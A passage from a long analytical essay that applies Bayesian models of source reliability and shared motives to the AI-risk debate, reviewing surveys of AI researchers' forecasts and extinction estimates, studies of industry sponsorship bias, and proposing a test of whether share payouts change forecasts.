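So far the speaker's interest has favoured the statement. Now suppose the head of a chip company says H is true, although he would lose sales if people believed him. If he were ignoring the facts, he would almost never say this, so let a be 0.05. With r still at 0.3, the ratio is 0.275 / 0.095, or 2.9, and belief in H rises from 20% to 42%. The woman who seemed to have nothing at stake raised it only slightly more, with a reliability of 0.9.

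His statement is convincing because it is also evidence that he is reliable. The listener initially gave that a 30% chance, and should raise it to 73% after hearing him say something so damaging to his own interests.

This is why it matters so much whether AI companies' warnings help or hurt them. In the model, Harrison Rolfes and Yoshua Bengio disagree about a. If a is 0.9, as Rolfes's remark about investors suggests, a warning from a company head with a reliability of 0.3 raises a listener's belief from 20% to 24%. If a is 0.05, as Bengio's word "admit" suggests, the same warning raises it to 42%. Since the companies have interests on both sides, a value near the middle is easier to defend, and at 0.5 belief rises to 26%. So a listener should give a statement much extra credit only if it clearly goes against the speaker's interest.

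### Ten speakers who agree

People on both sides of the AI debate like to point out how many experts agree with them, and such agreement can make quite a good case even when each expert is doubtful. Suppose ten speakers all say that H is true, each with a reliability of 0.3 and an a of 0.9. If they have looked at separate evidence and their reliabilities are independent, the listener can raise the ratio of 1.26 to the tenth power. The result is about 10, which raises belief from 20% to 72%.

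But suppose they all work in the same industry and own the same kind of shares, so that either all ten are reliable or none is. Belief is then only 22%, below the 24% that a single speaker would produce.

This happens because complete agreement is more typical of the unreliable group. Even if H is true, each reliable speaker has a 20% chance of seeing misleading evidence and not saying T, so all ten would say T only 11% of the time. Ten unreliable speakers would all say it 35% of the time. When the listener hears T from all ten, the probability that the group is reliable therefore falls from 30% to under 3%. If the group is reliable, H is almost certainly true, but it is much more likely to be unreliable, in which case its agreement is not evidence about H and the estimate stays at 20%.

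Some disagreement would make this group more convincing. If only eight of the ten said T, belief in T would rise to 29%, because a reliable group is more likely than an unreliable one to include a few dissenters.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse a similar effect in police line-ups. They assume that a small proportion of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness to a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues think the same reasoning supports a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if the judges unanimously condemned him.

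Real speakers are rarely all independent or all reliable together. The table shows what happens between these extremes, if members of each group share their reliability but the groups are independent of one another:

| How the ten speakers are divided | Belief in H after all ten say T |
|---|---|
| Ten separate individuals | 72% |
| Five groups of two | 49% |
| Two groups of five | 28% |
| One group of ten | 22% |

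So the number of separate groups that agree matters more than the number of people. One company head and one academic with unrelated reasons to be unreliable would raise belief to 28%, more than ten company heads who share a motive. If Scott Alexander is right that experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried, their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement from a few more executives. But they would have to be independent in other ways too, since people who depend on the same donors or learned the subject from the same writers might also be reliable or unreliable together. Likewise, ten investors who say the danger is small may add little to what the first one said.

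Speakers can also depend on one another without sharing a motive. If all ten are only passing on what the same report shows, they share the same evidence, even if their reliability is independent. Belief then reaches 48%, and no number of further speakers could raise it above 50%, because the report alone would justify only that much.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether people adjust for a background that sources share. When several sources supported an unlikely claim, participants trusted the sources less after the first report and then more as others agreed. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources had something in common, such as having attended the same poor school. Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts this pattern, so people seem able to make at least a rough correction when they are told about the connection.

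However, the result for the group of ten depends heavily on a. If a is 0.5 instead of 0.9, unreliable speakers are effectively tossing coins, and ten coins hardly ever land the same way up. Unanimity then shows that the group is almost certainly reliable, and belief in H rises to 92%, slightly more than the 90% that ten independent speakers would produce with the same a. Bovens and Hartmann proved that two reports from the same instrument can likewise support a hypothesis more than one report from each of two instruments.

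A critic who dismisses a consensus because everyone in it has the same motive is assuming that the motive almost entirely determines what they say. That assumption is less plausible for the heads of AI companies, whose interests are mixed, than for salespeople recommending their own product.

The specificity of the statement also matters. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book, discusses why an unlikely report from several independent witnesses can inspire more confidence than a likely one. Many people with a motive to frighten others would say that AI is dangerous. Far fewer would independently describe the same odd failure in the same kind of system, so *a* is much lower for that statement. If several people who haven't spoken to one another describe that failure, their motives are a poor explanation of the agreement.

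### Motives that carry information about the fact

In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, learning that a source is unreliable is not by itself evidence about whether the hypothesis is true. They call this an assumption and later examine cases in which it fails. It can also fail when we learn about a source's motive, because the motive can itself be evidence about the hypothesis.

Fear is the most important example. Suppose critics say that an engineer at an AI company warns people only because she is frightened. If she has been afraid of machines since childhood, that is a good reason to discount her warning. But engineers who see unreleased systems may be frightened by what they see. If 60% of them would be frightened if H were true and 30% if it were false, her fear has a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who thought H was 20% likely should raise that to 33% on learning that she is frightened,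 so the critics' explanation would support the claim they were trying to discredit. Calm among engineers who have seen the same systems would likewise be evidence against H.

Gunn and colleagues give a similar example about Roman pots. A laboratory test can show whether a pot came from Britain or Italy, but some makers contaminated their clay in a way that makes the test nearly always point to Britain. After a long run of British results, an archaeologist should suspect contamination and return to thinking the two origins equally likely. But if 80% of contaminated pots are British, contamination is evidence about the origin, and the archaeologist should end up about 80% confident that the pot is British.

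People's beliefs can also affect their finances. Someone who expects AI to go well is more likely to buy shares in AI companies, and someone who doesn't is more likely to work for a charity that campaigns about the danger. Their finances and opinions would then match even if money had never influenced what they think. To explain the opinion by the money, a critic has to show that the money came first, or that the opinion changed when the money did.

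The correlation can also run the other way, so that a speaker's claim is evidence that the claim is false. If company heads talk about doom to excuse slow progress, as Michael Burry suggested they might, they are more likely to warn when AI is less of a threat. Suppose they would assert H 70% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Their warning would then lower belief in H from 20% to 16%. This is one of the few ways a motive could make a claim less likely to be true than it was before anyone made it, but the inference requires evidence that these people do warn more when progress is slow.

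### A determined search that finds only weak arguments

A motive can also make a weak argument count against its own conclusion. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) had 723 people play a game in which they judged whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. One contestant would win a reward if the judge said longer, and another if the judge said shorter. The contestants could see all the sticks, but each could show the judge only one.

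A six-inch stick is slightly longer than average, so taken at face value it favours "longer". But a contestant who wanted the judge to say "longer" would have shown an eight-inch or nine-inch stick if there had been one. About two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. When these participants saw weak evidence, their average judgement was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had persuaded them of the opposite. The other third didn't expect this, and their average was 50.1.

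In the AI debate, this would apply to someone who badly wants to prove a claim, has the means to search for evidence, and offers only weak arguments. Suppose a well-funded group that wants to prove a claim H would find a strong argument 60% of the time if H is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the group searches for years and publishes only weak arguments, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, and someone who thought H was 20% likely should now think it about 10% likely. Similarly, if a company has tried hard to prove its system safe and can offer only vague assurances, its failure would be evidence that the system is dangerous.

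The group's failure to produce a strong argument is good evidence against H only if they would probably have found one if H were true. If they would find one only 15% of the time even if H were true, because the systems in question don't exist yet, their failure should lower belief in H only to 19%. Contestants in the stick game could see all five sticks, but nobody can see all the facts about future AI. A listener should therefore be slow to conclude that people's best arguments are weak because their claim is false. The listener also needs to have heard their best argument. An executive who makes a vague remark in a television interview may have a better argument in a technical paper.

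### When the motive belongs to someone who affects the outcome

The difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But the AI outcome also depends on what companies and governments do, and people's motives are direct evidence of what they will do. In a murder trial, prosecutors ask about the defendant's motive because it may have caused the killing, and they would do so even if the defendant never spoke. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, mention legal motives as evidence that needs a different diagram, one that starts with the motive.

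Suppose a disaster will happen only if H is true and a company releases a powerful system too early. If H is 20% likely and the company has a 50% chance of releasing too early, the risk is 10%. Now a listener learns that the company will lose a fortune unless it releases first, and raises the chance of an early release to 80%. The risk rises to 16%, though the listener has learned nothing about alignment and still thinks H is 20% likely. Learning that the company fears lawsuits might lower the risk by making an early release seem less likely.

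Accepting the accusation that AI companies warn of danger only to make money can therefore leave a listener almost as worried as before. Suppose the head of such a company says that H is true. Before hearing the accusation, the listener gives the head a reliability of 0.9 and the company a 50% chance of an early release, so H is 43% likely and the risk of disaster is 21%. After accepting it, the listener lowers the head's reliability to 0.3 and raises the chance of an early release to 80%. H is now only 24% likely, but the risk of disaster is still 19%. The listener trusts the warning less, but also thinks that greed makes an early release more likely, and the two changes nearly cancel out.

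If the head of the company had offered reassurance instead, both effects would have raised the estimated risk. With the same reliabilities and the same chances of an early release, discovering his greed would raise the estimate from 4% to 13%. The same standard applies in both cases. Greed makes him less believable and his company more reckless, but disbelieving a warning lowers the estimate, while disbelieving a reassurance raises it.

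Most people who argue about AI have little influence over how companies build it, so their motives matter only for judging their testimony. The motives of executives, large investors and politicians also help predict what they will do. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion are a reason to expect that the company will be under pressure to keep earning, though they are not evidence about how hard alignment is. Motives don't always predict conduct, however. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models despite strong commercial reasons to continue.

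### Whether the numbers are only guesses

Someone could accept all of this and still think it useless, because nobody has measured r or a for anyone in the AI debate. A person who dislikes warnings can assign a reliability of 0.1 to the people who make them and 0.9 to their opponents, and someone on the other side can do the reverse. Both can then calculate correctly and end up more confident.

Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, argue that beliefs can polarise even among people who follow Bayes' rule, because people who begin with different opinions of their sources give different weight to the same evidence. Prior beliefs about the claim can increase the polarisation. Suppose two listeners both think a speaker has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable speaker would have a 50% chance of saying H is true. If the speaker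 says H is true, a listener who already thought H was 90% likely should now think the speaker is 60% likely to be reliable, while a listener who thought H was 1% likely should put this at 29%. Collins and colleagues found the same tendency in 131 people, who trusted speakers more after hearing them say something expected and less after hearing them say something surprising. This is often sensible, but a person who starts out badly wrong will come to distrust the people who could correct him.

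The model may also give too little weight to what biased speakers say. Osimani and Landes point out that a biased source's reports can still depend partly on the truth. In medicine, a company's sponsorship makes a favourable result more likely, but the study can still find against the drug. Suppose someone with a strong motive would assert H 95% of the time if H is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Even a listener who is sure of the bias should raise their belief in H from 20% to 23% after hearing the assertion.

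Still, the choice of numbers isn't as free as it looks. The next table gives the listener's belief in H after one speaker says it is true, starting from 20% and with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2 as before:

| Reliability (r) | Interest against the statement (a = 0.05) | Mixed interest (a = 0.5) | Interest in the statement (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 26% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 47% | 35% | 30% |
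| 0.9 | 49% | 46% | 43% |

No figure in the table is below 20%. Even a critic who chooses the least flattering numbers can't turn a warning into evidence of safety, unless the motive is the unusual kind that makes people more likely to speak up when they are wrong. The same applies to a campaigner who thinks everyone offering reassurance has been bought. So someone who is nearly certain how AI will turn out can't have become so by exposing the other side's motives. Their certainty must come from their prior or from evidence about AI, which other people can ask them to produce.

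The numbers also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a critic says that a company head would warn about H 90% of the time regardless of the facts. The head can then deny H at most 10% of the time regardless of the facts, so a denial would go against his interest. With a reliability of 0.3, it should lower belief in H from 20% to 9%. The critic can't dismiss both the head's warnings about H and his denials of it as what he was bound to say. The critic could dismiss both if they were about different things, such as the size of the danger and the merits of the company's safety plan.

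Let a be how often people with a certain motive would make a certain statement regardless of the facts. For a single speaker with low reliability and an interest in being believed, the choice among plausible values of a hardly matters, because belief stays within a few points of where it began. The choice matters much more for a large group with a shared motive. Ten such speakers who agree bring belief to 22% if a is 0.9 and to 92% if it is 0.5. Anyone who alleges the motive can start to estimate a by counting how many of the people who have it actually make the statement.

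## Whether the alleged motives predict what people say about AI

An accusation of motive is partly a claim about people, and anyone can check that part without waiting to see how AI turns out. If a motive affects what people say about AI, people who have it strongly should say different things from people who have it weakly. Critics seldom make this comparison, but researchers have made it for one motive, the wish not to die.

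### Whether people predict AI just in time to save themselves

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, proposed the Maes–Garreau law, named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people who make hopeful predictions about a great technology tend to expect it just before the end of their own lives. The alleged motive is that people who think advanced AI will abolish death would like it to arrive in time to save them.

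*The Maes-Garreau Law*, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, recounts where the idea came from. Maes had collected public predictions of uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and compared each date with the year when the predictor would turn seventy. The years reportedly matched for every predictor. But Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data. Kelly then did a small search for predictions of the singularity, when technology would start to advance faster than people could follow. He found only that many people expected it within their lifetimes.

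Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a database of 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die. If the law were true, most of the 55 dates would fall close to the predictor's death. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of it in either direction. *AI timeline predictions*, a post about an earlier version of the analysis, gives 6 out of 37, or 16%.

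The 22% is only slightly above a rough estimate of what chance would produce. If people's predictions had nothing to do with their deaths, and were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side, 11 years out of 61, or 18%, would count as close. That is about 10 of the 55 predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala found 12. The estimate is rough because real predictions aren't spread so evenly. A better one would pair each prediction with the age of another predictor, chosen at random, and count again. Still, if fear of death largely determined the dates people chose, far more than 12 should have been close.

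AI Impacts instead calculated the correlation between people's ages and how many years away they thought AI was, using an edited version of the same data. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned eighty, people of thirty would say fifty years, people of sixty would say twenty, and the correlation would be −1. The actual figure was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in the predictions. Because correlations are sensitive to extreme values, a few forecasts of a century or more could hide a weak relationship between age and forecast, but probably not a strong one.

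These tests cover human-level AI, which wouldn't necessarily save anyone's life. AI Impacts points out that the wish to escape death should have more effect on predictions of uploading, so Maes may have been right about those.

Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on recent forecasts, many of which would fit the law badly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon was 27 when he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He could expect to live about fifty years past that date, and the hope of being saved from death is an unlikely reason to forecast that everyone could die.

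### The forecast that is always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. This joke, too, implies that researchers have a motive for their predictions, because a date in that range is close enough to make their work seem important but far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can show it was wrong.

The predictions showed the pattern. Of the 95, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did many of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI. But the alleged motive may not have caused the pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts seemed useful. Journalists and other amateurs don't have careers in AI research to protect, yet 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions fell in that range, compared with 21 of the 62 expert ones.

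In 2016 AI Impacts reported that this comparison was based on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had read one column as a list of experts, but it recorded how each prediction was made, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That entry could describe an expert who gave no reasons or an amateur who relied on experts. Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

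The error invalidates their finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. It doesn't affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which uses only ages and dates, or the total of 34 predictions out of 95, which is the same however the predictions are divided.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by what the predictors did for a living. One group worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can do:

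| Predictors | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the differences are what the career motive predicts. People whose work would seem most important if AGI were close were the most likely to say it was fairly close, and people outside the field were the least likely. Another explanation is that people who already think AGI is close are more likely to work on it.

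Later surveys count against the idea that the forecast always stays the same distance away. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, lists the years by which they thought machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the answer was 2061, 45 years away. It was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 at the end of 2024, only 18 years away. If researchers always chose a date about twenty years ahead, the date would have moved eight years later, but it moved 19 years earlier. The latest answer does fall between fifteen and twenty-five years away, so the joke would still seem true to someone who looked only at that round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting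 methods, cautions that the evidence for the original pattern comes from a limited dataset.

### What 1,580 researchers said about extinction

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which appeared in September 2026, covers the fourth round of the survey. The researchers, who had all published at leading AI venues, gave their answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio, their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 18.3%, and the median was 10%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

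The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in about a year. The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a fairly small shift can move the median from one to the other.

AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it looked for participants. This makes the survey less representative of the whole field, but it also makes the companies' profits a less likely explanation of the answers. The researchers also didn't answer like people with a common cause. When asked what speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But the figures combine everyone who answered, so they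 can't show whether employees of AI companies are more or less worried than academics.

The survey would also be misleading if worried people were more likely to answer it. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. In the 2023 round, about 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad a chance of at least 10%. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of that round, Paul Christiano calculated that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others. The same correction would reduce the 51% in the latest round to about 26%. In the most extreme case, nobody who ignored the invitation would have given a chance of 10% or more, and those who did would be only about 5% of the people invited.

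That extreme is very unlikely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but the check can't measure the opinions of people who didn't respond.

Wording is another possible source of error. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that it asked about extinction in four ways in 2023 and got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. Answers about dates varied much more. In 2024, researchers' estimate was 2042 for when machines could do every task, but 2098 for when AI could take over every occupation. Nobody has shown that any motive changes forecasts by as much as that 56-year gap. Portfolio also mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question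 about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. That doesn't contradict AI Impacts, since people can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

AI Impacts also has a point of view, and its blog includes a post called "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". People who distrust interested speakers therefore have a reason to check its survey methods, as they would if a chipmaker had run the survey.

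### Whether people in the industry answer differently

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* does compare people in different jobs. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for four of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
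| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If people in the industry warned about AI in order to sell it, they should have been more worried than academics. They were slightly less worried, which would fit the theory that money makes people complacent. But they also more strongly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time, which doesn't fit that theory. Only about one respondent in six worked in industry, so chance could easily explain gaps of this size. The answers also came from an academic survey, where respondents had little to gain by advertising.

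Safety researchers differed from everyone else by much more. Their jobs depend on people thinking AI is dangerous, so a critic could say this interest shaped their opinions. But they may have taken those jobs because they were already worried, and they had read more about the subject. There were only about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded Field's survey. They may therefore have shared teachers and reading as well as a motive.

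The third statement is relevant to wishful thinking, which AI Impacts suggested testing by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. If people believed what they wanted to, those who fear AGI should think it is far away. In Field's survey, the group that feared AGI most was also the most inclined to think existing methods could produce it. This is evidence against wishful thinking, although people who work on preventing a disaster might also like to think their work is urgent.

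Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a clearer division between companies and universities on whether automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

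A critic might say that the company researchers were promoting their employers' products, but those researchers might also know more, because they use systems that academics haven't seen. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an event on AI safety, traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when AI researchers had a bad reputation because earlier ones had promised too much. That caution could come from fear of looking foolish, but a history of failed promises is also a good reason to doubt new ones. The interviews can't separate these explanations, because the two groups differ in their employers, their access to information and the reputations they have to protect.

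Comparing AI practitioners with the public raises the same problem. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners viewed AI's long-term impact favourably, compared with 10% of the public. In a Pew Research Center survey the year before, the figures were 56% and 17%. Practitioners earn their living from AI, but they also know more about it and chose to work on it, and any of these could explain their greater optimism.

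Comparing what the same people say in public and in private avoids some of this problem. If company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors, they should sound more frightened in public than they do among colleagues. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, says that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private "to sound sensible". His statement counts against the theory that the warnings are advertising, but it is one man's account of conversations that outsiders can't check.

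### Unfamiliarity as an explanation

Field prefers an explanation that doesn't involve motives: people who worry less about AI know less about the arguments for worrying. His main example is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts he surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The more familiar people were with it, the less they agreed that the risks are overstated.

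The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the answers, though that is much more than age contributed to the predictions in the Maes–Garreau test. Some differences between groups were larger. Among people who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

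Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about it, so it isn't clear which came first. Field's survey included a small experiment that could help to settle this. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. He then asked for their opinions again. If participants were unconcerned mainly because they hadn't seen the arguments, the warnings should have made them more concerned. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect.

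Five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Its result still makes unfamiliarity less convincing as a full explanation. The most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about some of the mathematics and engineering behind existing AI systems, so critics of the warnings could likewise argue that ignorance of engineering causes alarm. Field's data support that explanation in much the same way as they support his own.

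### People who choose the field because of what they believe

Some people enter a field because of opinions they already hold, just as some people buy AI shares because they already expect AI to go well. In both cases, the opinion comes before the interest. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) contains results from a much older survey, in which the earliest date people could choose was 2012. Four groups estimated when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 among people connected with a conference on AGI, and 2050 among highly cited AI researchers. People at an AGI conference have a stake in AGI being close, but few people would attend if they thought it was two centuries away.

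The gap was also modest compared with the disagreement within each group. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 144 years for the AGI group and 110 years for the highly cited researchers. Knowing someone's group would therefore have helped very little in guessing the date they gave.

Stronger selection can produce much larger gaps. The audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median estimate ten times that of AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and attending an event doesn't give anyone a financial interest in the answer. The gap is probably due in part to who chose to attend, but the question was also worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

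Selection favours optimism too. According to the 2026 review of forecasting methods, surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since people who expect a field to fail tend to work on something else. So critics who say safety researchers are paid to worry and critics who say AI developers are paid to be hopeful may both be seeing the results of career choices, since an employer can hire people who already agree with it without changing anyone's mind.

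How much a listener should discount these people's opinions depends on whether money changed their minds or they chose their jobs because of opinions they already held. In the first case, their opinions depend partly on the money. In the second, their opinions may be as well founded as anyone else's, but a listener who hears only from people in those jobs will hear an unrepresentative sample. The listener can correct for this by also asking people in other jobs.

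### Where money does change conclusions

Medical research provides an example of good evidence of financial influence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. It combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. If 50 out of 100 studies with other funding reached favourable conclusions, about 67 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

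The sponsored studies generally did no worse on the standard checks for a badly run trial, and they did better on the check for whether patients and doctors were kept from knowing who got which treatment. A company can influence the result in ways that such checks may miss, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. Some of the difference may also be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But that doesn't explain why the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often.

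This gives people some reason to distrust interested speakers, and it is reasonable to expect a similar effect when AI companies report tests of their own systems. But the effect is much smaller than many accusations of motive assume. In the example, 33 of the 100 sponsored studies still reached unfavourable conclusions, although the companies had a clear interest in favourable ones. A reader who ignored every sponsored study would lose a lot of information.

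Lundh and colleagues could measure the effect of sponsorship because medicine has thousands of studies, many of them independent, and people generally agree on which conclusion helps the sponsor. With AI, there are no independently funded trials of future systems to compare with the companies' predictions, and critics disagree about whether a company gains more by frightening people or by calming them.

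### How well people judge other people's motives

Without measurements, critics have to estimate from experience how much a motive matters. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate it.

Miller and Ratner (1998), in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, asked students whether they would give blood. About 63% said they would do it for nothing and 73% for $15, a difference of 10 percentage points. When the students guessed how their peers would answer, their estimates were about 33% and 62%, a difference of 29 points. They were right that money would make people more willing, but they thought it mattered nearly three times as much as it did.

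Kruger and Gilovich (1999) studied what they called "naive cynicism". In one experiment, husbands and wives each estimated their share of the responsibility for good and bad things in their marriage, and predicted what their partner would say. They expected their partners to claim too much credit for the good things and accept too little blame for the bad ones. In fact, people tended to claim slightly too much responsibility for both, so vanity wasn't the main reason for their bias. They probably remembered their own actions better than their partner's.

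A similar mistake is easy to make about AI. Engineers who see AI systems misbehave every day may overestimate the danger because failures come to mind first, while engineers who see the systems work every day may underestimate it because successes do. Listeners who attribute either opinion to money would mistake the cause of a real bias, and would wrongly expect it to disappear if the engineers sold their shares.

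These experiments show that a strong feeling that someone must be biased is a poor measure of how biased they are. The feeling is as unreliable in people who distrust Anthropic's warnings as in people who distrust Jensen Huang's reassurances. The experiments don't show that interests are unimportant in the AI debate. Saying that one would give blood for $15 is very different from running a company with a stake worth billions of dollars, and large sums may influence people more than small ones.

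### A better test

Nearly all the evidence about AI compares different people at one time, so it can't separate the effect of an interest from the effects of knowledge and selection. A better test would record the same people's forecasts before and after their incentives change. Scott Alexander makes this kind of comparison when he observes that Dario Amodei was already worried in 2013, before he had a company. But it involves only one person, and Alexander chose him knowing how the comparison would turn out.

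The test would also need a comparison group, because estimates can change for reasons other than money. Suppose researchers ask a large number of AI engineers for the probability of a catastrophe. A year later, some of them have received valuable shares, and their average estimate has fallen from 20% to 14%. Among similar engineers who received nothing, the average has fallen from 20% to 16%, perhaps because of encouraging research. The shares would then account for at most 2 of the 6 points.

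Testing whether incentives affect people's forecasts requires a change in incentives that doesn't come with new information. A professor who joins an AI company gets a higher salary, but also sees unreleased systems, and may have taken the job because he had already become less worried. If his forecast changes, nobody can tell which was responsible. A date on which employees receive shares, or may first sell them, is much more useful if the company set it long in advance, because what employees can gain changes on that date without their learning anything new about how hard alignment is.

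Researchers should collect anonymous forecasts and track what the same people say in public. If public statements changed after the money arrived but anonymous forecasts didn't, the financial interest would be affecting what people say and not what they believe. If both changed, it would be affecting their beliefs too. Critics should have to say beforehand which way they expect the forecasts to move. Otherwise they could explain a rise in alarm as advertising and a fall as complacency, and no result would count against them.

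Anthropic's share sale has already happened, so it is too late to survey its employees beforehand. OpenAI may go public in 2027, which leaves time to collect forecasts from its employees before it does, and from people doing similar work at companies that aren't selling shares.

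## What counts as direct evidence about AI outcomes

Surveying OpenAI's employees before and after a share sale would show how much money affects their forecasts, but not how hard alignment is, because that depends on the AI systems and not on the people making the forecasts. Learning about the systems requires other evidence, and which evidence would help most depends on where the two sides' arguments differ.

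### Where the arguments come apart

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) covers nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman typically interviews guests for two or three hours, so they have time to give their reasons. Koçak and colleagues used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then break it into conclusions and the premises behind them. This produced 1,943 conclusions.

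Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, separately sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checked both answers against the source and made the final decision.

On existential risk, the guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and asked whether one person could hold both. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs the answer was no. The models then looked for premises that contradicted each other, and picked out the root disagreements, meaning those that didn't depend on any other disagreement:

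| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests stated more facts than anything else, but two-thirds of their root disagreements were about what will happen and what causes what. The rest were about definitions.

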